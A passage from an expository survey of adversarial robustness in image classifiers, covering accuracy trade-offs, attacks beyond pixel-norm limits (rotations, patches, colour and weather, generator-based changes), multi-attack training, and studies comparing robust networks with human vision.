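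Robust accuracy is also lower on the harder datasets. The leading CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, and Wu, Song and colleagues reached 82.45% and 44.07% with ViT-L/2. On ImageNet, where the limit on pixel changes is half as large, the top entry in *VanillaBench* has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The best ordinary network has 91.00% clean accuracy. The 62.12% may be slightly too high, because the entry uses MeanSparse, whose CIFAR-10 results fell under adaptive attacks.

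### Whether the cost is unavoidable

*VanillaBench* cites a theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) that the trade-off is inherent. As an invented example, suppose a classifier can use one strong clue and 1,000 faint ones. The strong clue has a value of +1 or −1 and points to the right class 95% of the time. Each faint clue leans towards the right class by 0.1 on average, with random variation ten times as large. Adding up the faint clues gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

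An attacker who may move every clue by 0.2 can make all the faint ones lean toward the wrong answer, and the sum is then right only 0.1% of the time. The solid clue is too large to reverse. A classifier that uses only the solid clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than the sum's. More training data would not help, because the faint clues really are useful and easy to change.

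Pang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes from the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer everywhere in the box around an image, even where the correct answer changes. The invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues show that this objection applies to real photographs. But the new definition has not yet removed the trade-off. With WideResNet-70-16 and a million generated images, Pang and colleagues reached 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 88.54% and 64.20% for the 2021 network described above.

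More data has reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2017, which suggests that much of the original loss was avoidable. Giving robustness more weight in TRADES also helps less than it did. In the 2019 experiments, a higher weight lowered clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised the weight from 2 to 6 on ViT-B/2 with 50 million generated images, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

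Combining networks can also recover some clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry on RobustBench, blends the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The early loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was largely due to too few training images. Some loss may still be unavoidable, as in the example with the faint clues, but nobody has shown how much of the remaining gap is.

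### AI agents set to improve adversarial training

If scaling up the current method requires too much computing, further progress needs better methods, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can find them. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 140 machine learning problems, including one on improving adversarial training under an L-infinity limit. An agent could rewrite the loss and the attack used in training, but not the network, the data or the final test. It received working code for PGD training, TRADES and other established methods, and could run at most three experiments. The task covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

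Lyu and colleagues score problems in groups, and their trustworthy learning group contains eight, including this one, three on designing attacks, and others on privacy and corrupted training data. On each measure, the worst established method scores 0, the best scores 50, and anything better scores above 50. The best human methods averaged 45.6 across the group, rather than 50, because different methods were best in different settings. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the five agents, with 39.4.

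Expert reviewers found that the five agents' methods were mostly new combinations of known parts. GPT-5.4 gave more weight to images that the network classified with low confidence or a small margin between the top scores, and also used the margin in the attack. Qwen 3.6 Plus combined TRADES with extra weight on the attacked images that the network found hardest. Of the five methods, Qwen's did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and worst on MNIST. Newer models have since overtaken all five agents, which had only three short experiments to work on a problem that human teams have studied for years.

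## Changes the pixel limit leaves out: other norms, rotations, colours and patches

Most of the robust accuracies so far are for an attacker who can only change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A real attacker might instead repaint a few pixels, rotate the picture, shift its colours, put a sticker on the object or alter the whole scene with an image generator. Adversarial training under the pixel limit helps against some of these changes, does nothing against others, and occasionally makes a network more vulnerable.

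### Why one limit does not cover another

The L-infinity and L2 limits each allow changes that the other forbids. On CIFAR-10, moving all 3,072 values by the L-infinity limit of 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Under that L2 limit, an attacker can move a single value by 0.5, which is about 16 times the L-infinity limit. An attacker can stay within both limits by moving up to 254 values by 8/255 and leaving the rest unchanged.

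An L1 limit of 12 lets an attacker turn four black pixels white, or move every value by about one brightness level. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They capped the change to any one value and reran three L1 attacks on ordinary networks. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset. So ordinary networks are about as vulnerable to thinly spread L1 changes as to concentrated ones. The results varied more for adversarially trained networks.

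Many changes that people hardly notice exceed all of these limits. Suppose a wall with a brightness of 60 meets a sky with a brightness of 200 along a vertical edge in a CIFAR-10 image. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes the values along that edge by 140 levels, more than 17 times the L-infinity limit. The L2 size of the change is about 5.4, more than ten times the L2 limit.

### Attacks under L1 and L2

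PGD works under other norms with a different step and projection. Under L2, the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit. Under L1, a unit of change to any value counts equally toward the limit, so the best small step changes only the value with the steepest slope, which makes the attack very slow. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, designed a faster version that changes a chosen share of the values with the steepest slopes at each step.

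When trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network design of Mądry and colleagues classified 71.0% of test images correctly under an attack with that limit. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose either that attack or an L1 perturbation totalling 2,000 brightness levels. An ordinary network scored 0% under either attack, so L-infinity training helped a little against L1 perturbations too.

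In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) compared three ResNet-18 networks, each trained against one norm. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with many methods, including some that use no gradients, under limits of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. In the last column, the attacker picks the best attack for each image.

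| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Best of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

L-infinity training protected well against L2 attacks of this size but poorly against L1 attacks. L2 training gave the best protection overall. The L1-trained network resisted L1 PGD reasonably well but failed against attacks that use only its predicted labels. Tramèr and Boneh had more success with L1 training, and their network kept 53.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either L1 or L-infinity. On MNIST, an L-infinity-trained network can look robust to L2 attacks when tested only with gradient attacks, but the full set of attacks cut accuracy to 13.6% under L2 and 4.2% under L1.

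Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. Their proof uses a problem like the earlier example with one strong clue and 1,000 faint ones. A classifier that has to withstand L-infinity attacks on this problem must rely on the strong clue, but an attacker with an L1 limit of 2 can flip that clue from +1 to −1. Using the same limit on the faint clues would change their sum by only 2, when that sum is typically about 100. A classifier that adds up the faint clues therefore withstands the L1 attack but fails under the L-infinity attack. They proved that no classifier for this problem can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Photographs are much more complicated, and they say that such simple examples do not necessarily show that the conflict is inevitable in practice.

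### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so a program can try a grid of 775 combinations.

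| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |

Under the worst combination of rotation and shift, L-infinity training raised accuracy by three percentage points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 25 on MNIST. The drop on MNIST came mostly from shifts. The worst shift alone reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 89.80% and the L-infinity-trained network's to 34.13%, while the worst rotation alone affected both about equally.

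The errors might occur because moving an image pushes part of the object out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each CIFAR-10 photograph on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off. The accuracy of an ordinary network trained on these images still fell from 91.81% to 6.55%.

PGD is poor at finding these rotations and shifts. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.69% accuracy against 200 gradient steps, but only 20.13% against the worst of ten random tries. As the angle and position change, the loss has many low peaks where gradient steps get stuck. This is a much smaller problem with pixel changes.

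For training, Engstrom and colleagues therefore tried ten random rotations and shifts of each image and used the one with the highest loss. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the grid attack to 69.17%, with 91.34% on unaltered images, but made training about six times slower. Classifying several randomly moved copies of each test image and taking a vote raised accuracy under the attack further, to 82%. So a network can learn to resist most of these attacks, but it has to see rotations and shifts in training.

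### Stickers and patches

An attacker who wants to fool a camera usually can't alter every pixel, but can cover part of an object with any pattern. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, simulated three such attacks on digital images, without printing anything: stickers on stop signs, patterned glasses on faces, and square patches placed anywhere in the picture. A physical pattern must still work after printing and from different angles, so physical attacks should be somewhat weaker than these.

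The stop-sign test used 40 images. Under the strongest sticker attack, an ordinary network classified 25% of them correctly. The best PGD-trained network, whose pixel limit was raised in stages from 4 to 16 brightness levels during training, reached 42.5%. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, reached 62.5%.

Patterned glasses covering 6.5% of a face were harder to resist. The most robust PGD-trained network fell below 40% accuracy against them. Its accuracy on unaltered faces was below 70%, and Wu and colleagues estimate that adversarial training had lowered it by about 20 points.

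They also proposed training on rectangles instead of small pixel changes. The program first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the loss most. It then runs PGD inside the rectangle, with a limit high enough to allow almost any pattern, and trains the network on the result. This raised accuracy on the stop signs to 90.5%, although the test stickers were several small rectangles in fixed positions. The table shows results for patches on faces, where the training rectangles covered about 10% of the image.

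| Share of the image covered | Ordinary | PGD training | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.30% | 94.15% | 99.30% |
| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 98.72% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 97.83% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 24.19% |

PGD training lowered accuracy against the smallest patches by 32 points and helped only against large ones. It did better on traffic signs, raising accuracy against 5% patches from 75.87% to 86.93%. Rectangle training worked far better than either alternative on faces, but its advantage nearly disappeared once the patch covered a quarter of the image.

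The PGD-trained face network resisted small pixel changes, as its training intended. It kept 73.62% accuracy under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, while the ordinary network fell to 0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the PGD-trained network failed against patches because small changes to every pixel are a poor model of a sticker.

### Colours, weather and other attacks not seen in training

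A defender who trains against rotations and stickers may face an attack they didn't train against. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test called ImageNet-UA for this situation. It has six attacks that defenders are asked not to use in training: L1 changes, elastic warping, fog, snow, striped noise, and changes to the frequency values that a JPEG file stores. In the snow attack, gradient steps adjust the brightness and direction of the snowflakes until the network makes a mistake.

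The score for each attack compares a network with networks trained to resist that attack. Kang and colleagues add up the network's accuracy at six attack strengths, divide by the total of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieved, and multiply by 100. They tested ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Mean score on the six attacks |
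|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best limit | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Moderate L-infinity training tripled the score on unseen attacks. Raising the training limit from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowered the score on unseen attacks by about five points. A defender who looked only at L-infinity results would therefore choose the network that does worse on unseen attacks. L2 training again transferred better to these attacks than L-infinity training. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* describes a later version of the benchmark with eighteen new attacks and reports a range of methods that improve robustness to them.

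A good average accuracy across attacks can hide a serious weakness to some of them. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested one CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10 trained against L-infinity attacks, on twelve attacks. The table shows eight of them.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 50.98% |
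| L2, 0.5 | 59.36% |
| Striped noise | 68.94% |
| Recolouring | 56.27% |
| JPEG | 54.02% |
| Snow | 36.79% |
| Pixelation | 20.57% |
| Smooth warping (StAdv) | 6.34% |

The recolouring attack applies one rule to the colours of the whole image, and the network resisted this attack better than the pixel changes it was trained on. StAdv moves pixels short distances so that the picture bends slightly, and it caused an error on almost every image. Average accuracy over all twelve attacks was 48.66%, but accuracy fell to 1.31% when the attacker could pick the most effective attack for each image. Comparisons between attacks are rough, because each has its own limit and no common scale covers both snow and warping.

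Fog, snow and blur also occur without an attacker. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced tests of such common corruptions, including CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Doing well on random corruptions is much easier than resisting an attack. In Kang and colleagues' examples, random fog and snow had little effect on the network, but optimised versions caused confident errors, even with fainter snowflakes. Pixel training doesn't reliably help with everyday variation either. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, random rotations and shifts left the L-infinity-trained networks less accurate than the ordinary ones on both datasets. Tramèr and Boneh note that studies of common corruptions also found no network that was best against all of them.

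### Training on several attacks at once

The most direct remedy is to include every known attack in training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions, both of which run each attack on an image. The "max" version trains on the result with the highest loss, and the "avg" version trains on all the results.

Maini and colleagues combined the attacks within PGD, in a method they call multi steepest descent. At each step, the method computes an L-infinity step, an L2 step and an L1 step, projects each onto its own permitted set, and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. The next step starts from there, so the attack can switch norms between steps. The table gives the method's results on CIFAR-10 under the same test as for the three single-norm networks.

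| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Best of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with L-infinity training alone, multi steepest descent raised accuracy under the best of all attacks from 15.6% to 47.0%, and lost less than three points under L-infinity attacks. The theoretical conflict between norms therefore had little effect here. The method was also easier to tune than the other two. On MNIST, it exceeded 50% robust accuracy in about two-fifths of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while "max" exceeded 40% in only a tenth of them.

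Training a network on several attacks takes more computation with each attack added. It may also worsen overfitting, since Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy in training but did far worse on attacked test images. The training also protects less well against an attacker who mixes the attacks. One of Tramèr and Boneh's networks, trained on both pixel changes and rotations with shifts, kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose between the two, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller amount of each.

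Defending a model against both pixel and colour attacks is harder than defending it against attacks under different norms. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, compared defences on CIFAR-100 against a standard L-infinity attack and a colour attack called ACE. One existing method kept 25.5% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, as much as training on that attack alone, but only 2.9% under ACE. Another kept 30.3% under ACE but only 4.7% under the L-infinity attack. Xie and colleagues note that pixel attacks mostly change fine detail, while colour attacks change broad areas evenly.

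Their own method uses this difference. A small classifier predicts which group of attacks an image comes from, and the main network then processes the image with filters trained for that group. Accuracy was 13.6% under L-infinity and 37.4% under ACE. This is a better balance, but the L-infinity accuracy is only about half of what L-infinity training alone achieves. The choice of filters also has no useful gradient, so Xie and colleagues used BPDA's smooth substitute in their attacks. An attack designed to fool the small classifier might still do better.

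### Perceptual distances

In 2021, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed replacing the pixel limit with a limit on how different two images look. Their defence, perceptual adversarial training, measures this with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's hidden activations for the two images. Shifting an image slightly may change many pixel values a lot but have less effect on activations that respond to edges and textures. One limit can therefore cover many kinds of change without the defender having to list them in advance.

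Such distances can differ between changes that fit within the same norm limit. In some of Shirian and colleagues' ImageNet tests, capping the change to each value lowered the LPIPS distance under the same L1 limit. But a neural network computes the distance, and its results may not match what people can see. Dai and colleagues say that this defence and others for unforeseen attacks are not highly robust across attacks, so a defender who relied on one permanently would have to accept many errors.

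### Adding attacks over time

Dai and colleagues assume instead that defenders will keep discovering new attacks and need to update their networks quickly. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against L2 attacks for 100 epochs. They then added StAdv warping, L-infinity changes and recolouring one at a time, training for ten more epochs for each.

Training only on the newest attack makes the network less accurate under earlier ones. Ten epochs of training on warping attacks lowered accuracy under L2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.45%. Dai and colleagues reduced this drop by adding a penalty on the distance between the network's class scores for the original image and for an attacked version. With the penalty, accuracy under L2 attacks fell less, from 69.84% to 62.22%.

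After training on all four attacks in turn, the main update method, which also revisits old attacks, had 34.92% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the four. Training a new network on all four at once with "max" gave 37.44% but took 61 hours instead of 27. The update method had higher average accuracy, 58.85% compared with 54.18%. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch produced more robust networks.

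The penalty also seemed to help the network against attacks not used in its training. A strong penalty raised the L2-trained network's accuracy under warping from 2.08% to 48.23%. This gain needs a harder test, because Dai and colleagues used only 20 gradient steps for the warping attack. Maini and colleagues list logit pairing, an earlier defence that also pulled class scores together, among those whose claims did not survive stronger attacks. The gain was much smaller in the test where the attacker could choose among twelve attacks. There, a weaker penalty raised the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy from 1.31% to 5.52%.

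### Whether the pixel limit is a useful test

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that the pixel limit matches few real attackers, and later experiments support this view. Wu and colleagues conclude from their results on stickers and glasses that pixel limits are "not particularly useful" for defending against the main physical threats. Kang and colleagues cite online advertisers, who alter their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones and have no reason to keep the changes within a norm limit. The choice of norm is also often arbitrary. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) note that researchers usually pick L1, L2 or L-infinity by default, and found that norms between L1 and L2 gave a better balance of sparse and smooth changes.

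Defenders of the limit reply that passing this simple test is a minimum requirement. Shirian and colleagues criticise how loosely an L1 limit describes a change, but they accept that norm limits let researchers compare attacks and networks reproducibly. Without such a standard, researchers could not have shown that so many published defences did not work.

Robustness to small pixel changes is a minimum requirement when the attacker can make every change the pixel test allows, and others too. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel, so a network that fails under small pixel changes will also fail against that person. But rotations and stickers are different kinds of change, not harder versions of small pixel changes. The network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only on rotations and shifts classified about 83% of images correctly under the worst rotation and shift, but had 0% accuracy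 under L-infinity attacks. If an attacker can reach a road sign but not the image file from the camera that reads it, tests with stickers and changes of angle are more informative than the pixel test.

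## Changes to what an image shows, made with image generators

An attacker needs separate rules to rotate a picture, recolour it or put a sticker on it. An image generator, a neural network that produces pictures, can make many kinds of change with one method. It can lengthen a bird's beak, darken a sky or alter the texture of fur. These are feature-level changes, which alter something the image shows, with no limit on how much each pixel's value may change.

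### Searching inside a generator

Many of these attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has two parts. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. BigGAN, the generator in most of the experiments below, was trained on ImageNet. It takes a class and 128 random numbers and returns an image of that class. Gradually changing the numbers can zoom in on the object, move it or turn it.

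An attacker can feed the generator's output to a classifier and raise the loss L(θ, G(z + δ), y), where the perturbation δ now changes the generator's input. Backpropagation through both networks gives the slope of the loss for each of the 128 numbers in that input.

Each number affects many pixels together, in combinations that the generator learned from photographs. Suppose an attack darkens the sky in an ImageNet picture of a volcano by 60 brightness levels. If the sky fills a quarter of the picture, the attack changes 37,632 values, each by 15 times the usual limit of 4/255. A person would still label the picture a volcano.

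Without a pixel limit, however, the original label may no longer be correct. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes the goal as an image that the classifier misclassifies but that is "naturally similar" to the original. No norm can enforce this similarity, and it conflicts with the aim of causing an error. Experimenters therefore have to ask people what the altered images show or use a computed measure of similarity.

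According to *ScoreAdv* (2025), early attacks that altered a GAN's input produced images of limited quality, and newer attacks use diffusion models. After each step in which the diffusion model removes noise, the *ScoreAdv* attack changes the image slightly along the classifier's gradient towards the target label. Other attacks start from an existing photograph, alter a noisy internal version of it and let the diffusion model reconstruct the image. *TRAIL* (2025) notes that such attacks may change a picture more noticeably than pixel attacks do, partly because the added noise is random.

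### Coarse and fine changes

An attacker can also alter the generator's hidden activations. Early layers determine which objects appear and how they are arranged, while later layers fill in edges, colours and materials. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) used this difference between layers to compare a classifier's robustness to coarse and fine changes.

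One attack perturbed the activations at 18 points in the image generator BigGAN, scaling each change by how much that activation normally varies. It used gradients to search for a perturbation that made the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label. The search began with a tight limit on the perturbation's total size and loosened it slightly after every step until the label changed, which usually took around a hundred steps. In one example, the classifier labelled a volcano "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted, a rocky outcrop appeared in the foreground and the texture of the trees changed.

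Five people judged whether each original picture showed the intended class and whether the altered version still did. Each test kept between 95 and 161 pictures. The table gives the average size of the perturbation needed to produce the chosen wrong label, so a larger number means a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
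| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, PGD training under L2 | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, FGSM training under L-infinity | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

Training on pixel changes made ResNet-50 14 to 19 times more robust to changes in the last six layers, but cut its robustness to changes in the first six to about a third of what it was without that training. It helped against changes in the middle layers, but only enough to match EfficientNet, which had no adversarial training. When the search could alter all the layers, it succeeded on more than 80% of the pictures for each of the four classifiers.

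Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on fine features such as texture. Pixel training teaches a network to ignore these, so it has to depend more on coarse features, some of which are also unreliable. For example, a network that has learned to expect a certain background behind an object can make a mistake when the background changes. They also cite Yin and colleagues (2019), who found that pixel-trained classifiers did worse against artificial fog and broad wave patterns.

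The gain against fine changes is more certain than the loss against coarse ones. An attacker who can alter all 18 layers can also alter only the middle six, so the smallest successful change across all layers can't be larger than the smallest one in the middle. But for three of the classifiers, the search found clearly larger changes when it could use all the layers. The sizes in the table are therefore only upper bounds on the smallest successful changes, and gradient masking could have made the ordinary networks' figures for coarse changes far too high. Dunn and colleagues did not repeat the test with a search that works without gradients. The pixel-trained networks were also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, at 58% and 55%, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

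Dunn and colleagues split a small MNIST generator into two halves. Adversarial training on pixel changes improved robustness to changes made in the later half, but made almost no difference for changes made in the earlier half, which controls coarse features. On ImageNet, the same training reduced robustness to coarse changes. They think this drop did not appear on MNIST because digits have few coarse features to vary.

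The layers in these experiments belong to the generator, not to the classifier under attack. A generator works from objects to pixels, the reverse of a classifier. If a classifier is weak against changes made in the generator's early layers, its own early layers are not necessarily at fault, because every altered picture enters the classifier as pixels and passes through all its layers.

A similar attack by Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, starts from real photographs. A second network converts each photograph into numbers that the generator can turn back into roughly the same picture. To make a classifier label a dog "broccoli", the attack starts with a picture of broccoli and makes it more like the dog, stopping before the label changes. The final image looks like the dog, with slightly different fur and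 a hint of green. Changes at the generator's first layer turned one bird entirely black, while changes at the third were close to ordinary pixel noise.

Čermák and Adam also attacked the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Every image the attack passes through already has a wrong label, so the attack always ends with an adversarial example, and the useful measure is how far that example is from the original. Measured by L2 distance, the digits had to change about 50% more than for an ordinary network when any wrong label would do, and about 60% more when the attack aimed for a chosen label.

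### Patches that reveal a network's associations

A pixel attack shows that a network can fail, but its noise says little about why. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used BigGAN to make patterns that a person can describe. In their most successful version, the generator draws a square patch covering one sixteenth of the picture, and the attacker adjusts the generator's activations:

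minimise over δ the average of [ L(θ, picture with patch, target label) + penalty ]

The average covers many pictures, positions and distortions such as blurring and rotation, so one patch has to work almost anywhere. The penalty discourages fine, noisy patterns. Optional terms encourage the patch to look realistic and resemble some class other than the target. These disguises worked imperfectly. For example, one patch meant to produce the label "pufferfish" shows a crane, but its colours and markings look somewhat like a pufferfish's, especially when the patch is small.

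Casper and colleagues compared seven ways of making patches to attack an ordinary ResNet-50, with 250 successfully disguised patches for each. An older method that adjusts the patch's pixels directly was the least effective at producing the target label. Pasting in real pictures of the target class gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24%, so the patches did not succeed just by showing the target object.

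They also made 100 disguised patches for a physical test, printed the ten best, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network's average confidence in the target label was 31%, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues looked for recognisable objects in the patches to find out what the network had learned. Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network went from 55% confident that the picture showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly. Other patches suggested that adding a blue object could make the network label an Indian elephant as an African elephant. Patches also showed that the network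 associated barber-pole stripes with barbershops, which is reasonable, and a particular type of skin with bikinis, which the researchers describe as a socially harmful bias.

These copy-and-paste tests check the explanation as well as the attack. If hidden noise in the patch had caused the error, an ordinary photograph of a traffic light would not have had the same effect. But the evidence is only a proof of concept, because a person had to interpret the patches, the team tried up to ten natural objects for most of the attacks, and the published examples are the six best of 50 pictures.

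Adversarial training can include these attacks too. For five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, Casper and colleagues trained the network on a mix of altered and unaltered pictures. Its accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 42 percentage points. But they made the altered pictures before this training, so the result doesn't show whether the trained network would withstand new attacks designed against it.

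### Evidence that robust networks are more like human vision

Casper and colleagues used networks adversarially trained against small pixel changes to help disguise their patches, because this made the patches easier for people to interpret. Several experiments suggest that this happens because such training makes a network respond to features that people also use.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people attacked pictures of animals. The attacks had an L2 limit of 30, which allows an average change of about 20 brightness levels if spread evenly. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories. Attacks made using an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect on what people chose, while attacks made using a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 3 changed about 90% of their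 answers.

Image changes made using robust networks could also steer people towards a chosen category, which they picked 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of that category, under the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect. People still needed about twice as large a change as the networks did for the same effect.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activations in one layer of a network as a photograph did. The network then processes the two images almost identically from that layer onwards. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, a person should recognise the same object in both images.

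Feather and colleagues found that people recognised images matched at the early layers of ordinary networks, but did little better than chance on those matched at the last layers. Adversarial training brought networks closer to human vision, making the late-layer images much more recognisable, though still harder to recognise than real photographs. Training on random noise of the same size did not have this effect. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, higher robust accuracy did not reliably go with more recognisable images (the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant).

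Recordings from monkeys support the same conclusion. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust version predicted almost equally well how neurons in an area that responds to objects would react to natural pictures. The researchers then used each network to design pictures that should raise or lower a neuron's activity by set amounts. The robust network's pictures did this precisely, and controlled the neurons much better than the ordinary network's. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) reports that pictures from robust networks looked more "shape-like" and those from other networks more "texture-like". This fits Dunn and colleagues' suggestion that pixel training makes a network rely less on fine features and more on coarse ones.

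### Images that split pairs of robust classifiers

Another way to compare networks with people is to build images that two networks label differently and ask people which label is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, made small images of this kind by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels. When one of two MNIST networks had L2 adversarial training, the images showed traces of digits, and people tended to agree with that network. But when both networks were trained only to assign labels, the images often looked meaningless to people.

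To get images that people can recognise, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched BigGAN's inputs instead. They used four ImageNet classifiers trained with PGD under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, which makes six possible pairs. For classifiers f and h and two classes A and B, the search minimised

−log f(A | image) − log h(B | image)

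This is low only when f is confident that the image shows A and h is confident that it shows B. The search adjusted the 128 random numbers and the mix of the two classes. It ran for up to 500 rounds, trying 22 candidates in each round and shifting towards the better ones. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

Eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships, give 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair of classifiers. There were three images for each assignment and each pair of classifiers, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two labels the classifiers had given, so ten people judged each image.

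Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built to target it, about the rate of random guessing. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

Much of the first result follows from the design. The two classifiers in a pair always give different labels, so exactly one matches each person's choice, and their scores must average 50%. The scores of all four classifiers average 50% for the same reason. Four classifiers that were each close to human judgement would also score about 50% here if they made their mistakes on different images.

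Reznik and colleagues reply that the design does not force any one classifier to score 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four classifiers is much closer to people than the others, but it can't show how far the four as a group are from people.

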